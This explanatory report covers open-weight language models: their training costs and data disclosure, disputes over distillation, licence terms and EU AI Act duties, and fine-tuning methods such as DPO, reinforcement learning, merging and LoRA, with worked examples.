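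How far to go beyond the rule is a matter of judgement. Google seems to have scaled Gemma 3's training data with model size. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) lists 4 trillion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter version and 12 trillion for the 12-billion one, about 1,000 tokens per parameter for both. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model, so the 1.7-billion-parameter version had about 21,000 per parameter. Each further trillion tokens improves such a small model less than the one before, but the developer pays for them only once, and everyone who runs the model benefits from its small size.

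### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks down the cost of the model, assuming that an H800 processor rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

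The number of processor-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates from general formulas that a model of this kind should take about 2.5 million. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price for computing. The six-operations rule implies that each processor averaged about 340 trillion operations per second during pretraining, which is less than the 400 trillion Meta achieved on the related H100.

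The total is the rental value of the processors for one successful training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and the test runs used to choose the architecture, methods and data. The rental price also doesn't show what the company paid for its cluster of 2,048 processors. The table has no entry for staff, data acquisition or the development of R1. An early version of R1 generated the reasoning examples used in V3's post-training.

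BLOOM's final training run caused about 37 per cent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and other work, such as intermediate runs and evaluation, caused the rest. If DeepSeek's computing time was divided in the same way, its total computing cost, including test runs, would be about $15 million. This is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek had already built V2 and may have needed fewer experiments than a first-time collaboration, or may have chosen to run many more.

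Even so, V3 was cheap to train for its quality. At Meta's reported speed, Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 26 million H100 hours, or $53 million at the same $2 an hour. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models, V3 scored 87.1 on MMLU and 64.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 84.4 and 52.8 for Llama. Most of the saving comes from V3 activating 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

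### How much developers disclose about their data

Meta became less open about its training data as its models grew. The LLaMA paper names seven sources, most of which anyone can collect. The Llama 3 paper gives percentages for broad types of text and describes the filters in detail, but it doesn't name the sources, so nobody outside Meta could reassemble the corpus. Zhipu also became less open, naming the Pile and WudaoCorpora as sources for GLM-130B but describing only kinds of text for GLM-4.

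Secrecy about data makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. In a test, Meta added the practice problems that accompany two mathematics benchmarks to the last stage of pretraining. The score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 6.4 per cent on the harder MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Meta left such problems out of this stage when it trained the released models. With most other models, outsiders cannot check whether the developer did the same. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for small models, which gain the most from such problems.

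BigScience published as much of ROOTS as it thought it could, and anyone can download 223 of the 498 components. It withheld the other 275 because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original custodians, but researchers with a suitable project could apply to work on the full corpus.

The training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin is published, so researchers can search it or retrain a small model without one of the sources to see what changes. The training data for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 is not published, so researchers can only investigate it by prompting the finished model. A model may reproduce a text it was trained on, but a text it fails to reproduce could still have been in the training data.

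### The dispute over training on closed models' outputs

Undisclosed training data is also the subject of a dispute between American and Chinese developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own, a form of distillation that Anthropic's terms of service forbid. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

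These exchanges would make up a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what GLM-5 was trained on. They could matter much more in post-training. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples, so the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would equal a tenth of it, and those attributed to MiniMax almost nine times as much. Outsiders can't tell how many of the exchanges were used to train a released model without the post-training data.

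When OpenAI made a similar accusation in early 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. Such text is now common enough that Zhipu tries to filter it out of its science data. Training on these pages could reasonably explain why a model occasionally sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not explain millions of exchanges through false accounts. Critics of the closed developers reply instead that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

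Developers can use closed models to select training problems, as well as to supply answers for a new model to copy. For GLM-5's reinforcement learning, Zhipu looked for mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger "teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. The teacher models' success showed which hard problems were worth training on. GLM-5 then learned from its own attempts at them, with a reward for each correct result.

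## How licences bind those who build on a model

Anthropic's complaint rests on its terms of service, which apply to customers of a hosted model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is instead bound by a licence, which determines who may run the weights, whether they may change and pass them on, and sometimes what they must call the result. Some licences also cover the model's outputs, which matters to anyone who wants to train another model on them.

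Permissive licences impose few conditions on people who build on a model. MIT requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Apache 2.0 also requires people who pass on changed files to mark them as changed. It grants a licence to the contributors' patents, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Lambert lists DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

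Both texts predate large language models and refer to software. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, a permissive licence from 2025, covers weights, data and code together. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law and places no conditions on outputs.

### The first licences

Meta released LLaMA for non-commercial research only and reviewed access requests case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread to people who had never accepted Meta's terms. Meta sent copyright complaints, including one against a GitHub project with a download script, but it could not recall the copies.

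Some groups that built on LLaMA tried to respect its licence. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed Meta's original weights to reconstruct the model.

BigScience let anyone, including companies, use BLOOM subject to the 13 use restrictions in its Responsible AI Licence. For example, users may not publish the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, or use the model to give medical advice. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative model must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence's definition of a derivative includes a model trained on BLOOM's outputs, so the restrictions can apply to a model that contains none of BLOOM's weights. The code has a separate Apache 2.0 licence.

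ChatGLM-6B also had separate licences for its code and its weights, with only the code under Apache 2.0. The weights licence at first prohibited commercial use, military use and acts that might undermine China's national security, and it required disputes to go to a court in Beijing. From July 2023, companies could use the weights commercially for free after filling in a registration form. A developer who saw only the Apache label on the code could easily have assumed that it covered the weights too.

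### One company under three licences

Suppose a company in Lyon makes software for shipping agents and earns $30 million a year. It plans to fine-tune a model to draft customs declarations, build the model into its product, and later publish the fine-tuned weights.

With a base model under Apache 2.0, such as one from the Qwen3 family, the company has no duties while it only runs the model on its own servers, even for paying customers. If it publishes the fine-tuned weights, it has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark what it changed. It can choose any name that does not infringe a trademark and can train other models on the outputs.

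The Llama licence imposes more conditions, including one that depends on where a company is based. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to companies with their principal place of business in the European Union. Both released versions of Llama 4 are multimodal, so a company based there cannot build on either. A company based in Boston could build on them and sell the result in France. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, its developers could even do the work in a French office.

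The Lyon company can still use Llama 3.3 70B, which handles only text. Its duties then depend on what it does:

- **Offering the product.** The company must display "Built with Llama" prominently and supply the licence or a link to it. According to Meta, the first few sentences of an "about" page are prominent enough, but a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not.
- **Publishing the fine-tuned weights.** It must also include a notice file and start the model's name with "Llama".
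- **Training a separate model on Llama's outputs.** If the company distributes that model, its name must start with "Llama" too, although the model may contain no Llama weights. A "Built with Llama" label is not required in this case. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not allow such training at all, and Meta has permitted it since Llama 3.1.

The company must also follow an acceptable use policy. It may use Llama to draft customs forms, but it could not extend its product to run port cranes, because the Llama policies forbid using the models to operate heavy machinery. Meta gives the similar example of an electric utility, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, whatever official certification it holds, but may use it for work unrelated to running the grid. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions.

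The best-known clause in the Llama licence requires a licensee to get a separate agreement from Meta if it and its affiliates have more than 700 million monthly active users, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a machine-written summary of the Llama 3 terms. The limit applies to the number of users in the month before that version of Llama came out, so a company that reaches 700 million later keeps its rights. The clause therefore affects only a handful of Meta's largest competitors and would not affect the Lyon company.

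The Kimi K3 licence requires some companies that run a "Model as a Service" business to get a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. The requirement applies if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model, for inference or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data.

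A customs tool with K3 built into it does not count as Model as a Service, so the Lyon company can sell it freely despite its $30 million in revenue. If it later sells an interface that lets customers send the fine-tuned model any prompt, it will need Moonshot's agreement. The clause covers any hosted model, not just K3. Read literally, it means the company needs an agreement even to put K3 in the customs tool if the company or its parent already sells this kind of access to another model.

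Purely internal use is exempt, as is any use through Moonshot's own products or a certified hosting partner. A small company can therefore qualify for the exemption by renting K3 from a certified partner, though it then depends on that partner's prices and terms.

### What the revenue thresholds measure

Moonshot's conditions have become stricter over two generations of models. Kimi K2 had an MIT licence with an extra paragraph that required very large products to display the model's name. Maffulli (2025) brought that paragraph up for discussion on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* ("badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display the maker's name or logo). Willison (2026) notes that the K3 licence no longer calls itself a modified MIT licence and now also requires a separate agreement.

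| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Name to display | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, gpt-oss | Nobody | None | None |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | "Built with Llama" | Acceptable use policy |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models, with revenue over $20 million in 12 months | "Kimi K3", if a product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Applicable law only |
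| Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue over $20 million a month | "Built with Muse" | Acceptable use policy |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose products using M3 bring in over $20 million a year | "Built with MiniMax M3", for any commercial use | Five prohibited categories, including military use |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models, with revenue over $10 billion in 12 months | None | None |

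A $20 million figure appears in three of these licences but refers to different things. Moonshot counts all revenue of the licensee and its affiliates. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause therefore works more like a general requirement for hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot than an exemption for small firms.

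MiniMax counts the revenue of the products that use M3, whether or not the company sells access to a model. If the customs tool brings in $12 million a year, the Lyon company has to send MiniMax one email notice and display the label. At $21 million, it would need prior written permission. The free grant covers only non-commercial purposes, and "commercial use" includes any use intended mainly for commercial advantage. The licence has no exemption for internal use, so a company that runs M3 privately to cut its costs may still need to notify MiniMax.

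*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the threshold for Muse Spark Open as $20 million a month across the whole business, or $240 million a year. In a lecture five days later, Lambert describes it as a threshold for inference services. If so, it may matter only to companies that sell access to the model. Meta's announcement is less specific, describing "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

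GLM-5.3's condition is the narrowest. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the release, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Zhipu decides what the review covers. The revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, so the condition affects the giant cloud companies and hardly anyone else. These companies cannot know in advance what Zhipu will ask for, and the clause does not limit the review to security problems in the ordinary technical sense. The rest of the licence is permissive.

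### Moves in both directions during 2026

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, replacing the custom terms it had used for the first three generations. Those terms listed prohibited uses and reserved Google's right to restrict a user's access, remotely if necessary, although that right is hard to exercise over a file on someone else's computer. Apache 2.0 doesn't give Google this right.

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August, without the user threshold, acceptable use policy or naming rules of the Llama licences, but put custom terms on the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argues that giving away the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue, since it was unlikely to sell much access to a model of that size in competition with Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The analysts also expect hardware makers and software companies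 to prefer Apache 2.0, because they avoid building products on a licence with conditions attached.

The same reasoning explains why conditions appear on the largest models. Few users can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters themselves, so most will pay a hosting company. Without a revenue clause, that company can sell access to the model without paying its developer. Moonshot and Meta can use their thresholds to negotiate a share of this revenue. Zhipu's clause for GLM-5.3 does not require payment, but it is a condition that GLM-5.2, released under the MIT licence, did not have.

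Size alone does not determine the licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence even for models larger than Muse Spark Open. Mistral had earlier reduced the conditions on its Large models, releasing Large 2 under a research licence in 2024 and Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

Lambert thinks complex licences are an unnecessary risk for developers that want to win back users, although he concedes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. For Muse Spark Open, he is particularly concerned that the conditions extend to outputs and derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether a company can safely use the model to generate training data. The licence does allow internal research and applications.

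### How often derivatives drop the original terms

A licence condition on derivatives works only if everyone who builds on the model passes it on, and many do not. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a project used a model, the project's permissive licence omitted the model's restrictive terms.

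Not all of these cases are breaches, because a project's licence may cover only its own code. For example, a program that downloads Llama when it starts can have an MIT licence without changing the terms of the weights. But the figure shows how often a user could read a project's licence and miss a restriction on the model it uses.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing models directly with the models they derive from. Among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the researchers found that licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require derivatives to keep the same terms), often in violation of the original licence. BigScience intended the opposite when it required each user to pass on its restrictions.

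Even well-known developers do not always follow naming rules. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Llama 3.3's licence requires the name to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek also labelled the model as MIT-licensed. Nvidia followed the naming rule with names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron. According to Lambert, almost no one complies with the display requirements.

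The Lyon company should therefore trace a fine-tuned model back to its original developer and read that developer's terms as well as the fine-tuned model's licence label, because someone who fine-tuned a Llama model cannot grant rights that Meta withheld.

### Whether a court would enforce these terms

Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court. The main uncertainty is whether copyright protects weights at all.

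Copyright protects works that people create, so it may not cover a language model's weights. An algorithm sets them, and no engineer chooses any particular value. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image because the applicant had named a machine as its only author. A developer can argue that the weights still reflect human decisions, because its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. But effort and expense do not qualify a work for copyright, and it is hard to identify anything expressive in a list of billions of numbers.

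If copyright does protect the weights, a developer can act against anyone who copies them outside the licence. US courts already enforce open-source software licences in this way, following *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence is only a contract and binds only those who accepted it. It would bind the Lyon company, which clicked "accept" before downloading Llama, but probably not a stranger who got the same file from a copy with no licence attached, or the people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA.

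European law also protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble, whether or not they are creative. This protection fits weights poorly, because a database consists of items that people can look up individually, while a single weight means nothing by itself.

Developers write their licences with this uncertainty in mind. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence grants permission under the company's "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, which covers whatever rights Meta turns out to have. Moonshot puts a copyright notice at the top of the K3 licence and includes the weights in its definition of software, but neither company's wording can create a right that the law does not provide.

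Meta confirms that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers, so it relies on others to report licence violations. It can check far more easily whether a published model has the right name, or whether a large cloud company is selling access. Revenue thresholds are probably easier to enforce than restrictions on use, because large hosting companies are few, advertise which models they offer, and have reason to stay on good terms with a developer whose next model they will want to sell. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse licence.

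### Lighter duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives some open-source models a legal advantage. Article 53 imposes four main duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
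4. Publish a summary of the training content.

A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two obligations if they also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence qualifies for the exemption only if it lets people use, change and redistribute the model. Limits such as "research only", a threshold based on the number of users, or a separate commercial licence for certain uses disqualify it. MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify. The Llama licence does not, because of its user threshold. Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and MiniMax M3 also appear not to qualify, because they require separate agreements for some commercial uses. The test is separate from the Open Source Initiative's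 definition, so a model can qualify even if its developer does not publish the training code.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Constantin argues that a frontier release exceeds this threshold and so would gain nothing from the exemption. This is not true of every flagship model. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold, but pretraining GLM-5 took only about two thirds of it. However, post-training also counts towards the total, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

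A company that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of its own. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. If the Lyon company fine-tunes all the weights of Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens, it uses about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Alibaba used 1.7 × 10²⁴ to train the model, so to reach the threshold the company would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, 120,000 times as much text. Where the original computation is unknown, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The company's fine-tuning would still be thousands of times below that threshold.

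Ordinary fine-tuning almost never comes near either limit. A company that exceeds the relevant limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The customs tool is an AI system rather than a model, so the Act's separate rules for systems apply to it whatever the licence on the weights.

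## How third parties fine-tune a released model

Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation of pretraining, because the released weights already hold most of the grammar, facts and programming skill the new model needs. Many projects combine two or more of the following methods.

| Method | What goes in | What happens to the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Plain text | Training makes each next token more probable | Computing time |
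| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good answers | Training makes the answers more probable | Writing or generating the answers |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Training widens the gap between them | Judging the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems that a program can check | Training makes successful attempts more probable | Generating many attempts |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers or probabilities | Training brings the model closer to its teacher | Running the teacher |
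| Merging | Several fine-tuned models | A program averages them | Almost nothing |

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats the original training task on new text, usually to add a language or a subject. In *BLOOM+1* (2022), Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues tried to teach BLOOM eight languages that were not in its training data, including German, Russian, Korean and Guarani. They used versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters and at most 100,000 text samples per language. Each run covered at most 205 million tokens, less than a thousandth of BLOOM's pretraining.

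"BLOOM+1" compares two ways of adding a language to BLOOM: retraining the whole model, and training adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer while the original weights stay fixed. Retraining the whole model worked best for the smallest BLOOM, but adapters did better in models above 3 billion parameters. At the larger sizes, the fully retrained models predicted Russian text better than the adapted ones but did worse on Russian language-understanding tests. A falling loss (prediction error) on the new text is therefore an unreliable sign of success. Performance in Guarani, which had only 30,000 sentences of training text, improved only in the larger models.

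Cursor, which makes a code editor, used continued pretraining on a much larger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 (1.04T / 32B) mostly on code, in sequences of 32,000 and then 256,000 tokens, before a short round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether continued pretraining helps later reinforcement learning, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Lower loss after continued pretraining was associated with higher reward after reinforcement learning, but the comparison included only three runs.

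Before Moonshot commented, outsiders had noticed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor accessed the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership (reply reproduced in Willison, 2026).

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers. The program usually computes the error only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

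Two projects that fine-tuned LLaMA made the method popular in March 2023. To make Alpaca, researchers at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500, then trained LLaMA-7B on them in three hours on eight A100 GPUs, for less than $100. The project's student authors compared the two models' answers blind and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Training the 13B version cost about $300, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers at about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

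These comparisons probably overstated the quality of both models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found later that year that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters with their style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

Later fine-tunes use much more data. Nous Research, an American developer, trained Hermes 4 14B from Qwen3-14B on about 5 million samples totalling 60 billion tokens, 50 times as many tokens as it had used for Hermes 3. That is still less than 0.2 per cent of Qwen3's pretraining data.

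In November 2026 Nous Research also used supervised fine-tuning for a narrower purpose, to change how Qwen3.8-27B answered politically sensitive questions. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) explains that Qwen refused or deflected some of these questions and answered others in the Chinese government's terms. Nous collected 34,878 prompts and had Inkling answer them. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) says the company chose an open teacher to avoid the limits that closed developers place on distillation. Nous kept 29,236 of the answers and trained all the language weights on about 52.8 million tokens.

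| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with propaganda | 22% | 0.9% |
| The same, on freedom of expression | 60% | 1% |
| Fact score (0 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Answers with a fact score of 0 | 359 of 803 | 216 of 803 |
| Hermes Bench | 65.77% | 65.60% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67% | 70% |

Another model, Grok 4.7, judged the answers without being told which model wrote them, and had to quote the phrase behind any finding of propaganda. Training changed the framing of Qwen's answers far more than their factual content. Inkling, the teacher model, scored 3.96 for facts, so Qwen closed well under half of the gap between them. Nous also wrote the test. It removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but both sets cover seven broad topics, so the results may not carry over to other topics.

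The run took about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, estimated at six per parameter per training token. That is roughly six hours on one H100 at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1. Real runs on small clusters are less efficient, but this one clearly needed little GPU time. Memory was the harder requirement, because training every weight of a 27-billion-parameter model takes over 400 gigabytes.

### Preference training

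For some tasks it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, trains on such pairs directly. For each answer y, the program computes how much training has changed its log-probability,

Δ(y) = log p(y) − log p_start(y)

where p_start is the probability under the model before this stage. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

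Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first, neither answer's log-probability has changed, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the better answer's log-probability has risen by 2 while the worse one's has fallen by 1, the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.55.

Direct preference optimisation needs probabilities from both the starting model and the new one, which takes extra memory or a separate pass through the data. Hugging Face used it in 2023 to train Zephyr, a fine-tune of Mistral's first 7B model, on about 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test also graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.86 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Zephyr's score was probably helped by GPT-4 both rating the training answers and grading the test.

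### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires no model answers, only a way to check attempts. A common version works as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program scores each one, for instance by running the code against hidden tests.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less so.

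If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The starting model must therefore already solve some of the problems some of the time.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has used the method on three generations of its SWE models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes training from Kimi K2.7, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a successor trained from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

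| Test | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

Moonshot had already applied a great deal of reinforcement learning to both Kimi models, so these gains are evidence that a well-trained model can still benefit considerably from more of it. Cognition designed FrontierCode, but the improvement on Terminal-Bench, which others designed, supports the same conclusion.

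Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026) presents another model trained from K3 using only reinforcement learning. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1 for SWE-2 and 19.9 for Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's own update. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, it scored 50.0, below Kimi K3.1's 59.7. The training also improved the model's hacking ability as a side effect. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, SWE-2.1 scored 27.3, up from 12.1 for SWE-2.

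Long training runs can stall because the model settles on a few habits and stops exploring. Pan and colleagues trace part of the problem to very improbable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the model samples the third in an attempt that fails. The training update lowers the third token's score and raises the other two in proportion to 0.70 and 0.29, so the most probable token's lead grows. Cognition reduced the effect by excluding the least probable tokens from sampling.

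Generating attempts takes so much computing that Cognition spread the work for SWE-1.7 over clusters on three continents. Cursor trains Composer 2 in copies of real editing sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. The training also rewards clear communication and penalises needlessly long work. Cursor found that the average attempt and the best of several both improved during training, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems as well as to choose solutions it could already find. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only improves that choice.

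*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor started from the same Kimi weights and used the same recipe to make Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cisco trained a small model in a similar way, applying supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to IBM's 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 to make Antares, a model for security work in a terminal.

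### Distillation and merging

DeepSeek's R1 models of January 2025 are the best-known case of distillation between families. The company collected about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them with R1's written reasoning, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of six Qwen and Llama models, with no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the students solved the following shares of problems at the first attempt:

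| Starting family | Size | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 70.0% |

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32B Qwen for more than 10,000 steps, but the model reached only 47.0 per cent. Training a small model on a strong teacher's outputs therefore took less computation and worked better than having it discover the same methods by trial and error, though someone has to train the teacher first.

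A student model learns more from the same text if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, rather than only the token the teacher wrote at each position. But with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 entries, storing all the probabilities at 16 bits takes about 256 kilobytes per token of text, or 256 terabytes for a billion tokens. Arcee AI's *Open Models and Libraries* describes how the company stored only the highest scores from Llama 3.1 405B. To train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores, the company first gave it Llama's vocabulary, because the two models had different ones.

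Merging combines finished models without training. If W₀ is a matrix of the common starting model, and W₁ and W₂ are the versions that two fine-tuning runs produced, a simple merge is

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

When two models are merged with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, a weight that started at 0.50 and became 0.56 in one model and 0.48 in the other ends up at 0.52. The matrices must have the same shape, and the models normally need a common ancestor, because otherwise weights in the same position have unrelated functions. Arcee AI's *Arcee-SuperNova* describes a 2024 model made by combining merging with distillation from Llama 3.1 405B into the 70B version. Merging takes little more than the time to read and write the files, but it is hard to predict whether two skills will survive it, so developers try several settings and test the results.

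### How LoRA works

Any of the training methods above can adjust all the weights or only a small addition to them. Hu and colleagues proposed the most widely used addition in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original matrix W, with d rows and k columns, unchanged and uses

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 8. Training adjusts only A and B. The constant α sets the strength of the addition, and dividing by r lets a developer change the rank without searching for a new learning rate (the size of the training steps). B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

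With r = 1, B might be the column (0.1, 0.2) and A the row (1, −1). Their product has rows (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2), which are multiples of each other. LoRA can thus change every number in W, but each row of the change must be a combination of the r rows of A.

The two small matrices contain r(d + k) parameters, while W contains d × k. In LLaMA-7B, the query and value matrices are both 4,096 by 4,096, so at rank 8:

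- One matrix: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained parameters, against 16.8 million in the original
- Two matrices in each of 32 layers: 64 × 65,536 = 4.2 million
- Share of the model's 6.74 billion parameters: 0.06 per cent

Adding the other two attention matrices and the three in the feed-forward network raises this to 20 million, or 0.3 per cent.

The largest saving is in memory. Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the correction), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for running averages of the gradient and its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the memory taken by those averages was a main motive for LoRA, which needs them only for A and B. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or half a byte if stored in 4 bits.

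| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA over 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 108 GB | 13.5 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 432 GB | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,043 GB | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 44,800 GB | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures exclude the adapter, which adds less than 0.1 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B at rank 8, and each layer's intermediate results, which can add many gigabytes on long texts. Researchers at the University of Washington introduced the 4-bit version as QLoRA in 2023 and used it to fine-tune LLaMA-65B on a single 48-gigabyte card. *LoRA* reports a smaller, threefold reduction in memory for GPT-3, which implies that its baseline needed closer to 6 bytes per parameter than 16.

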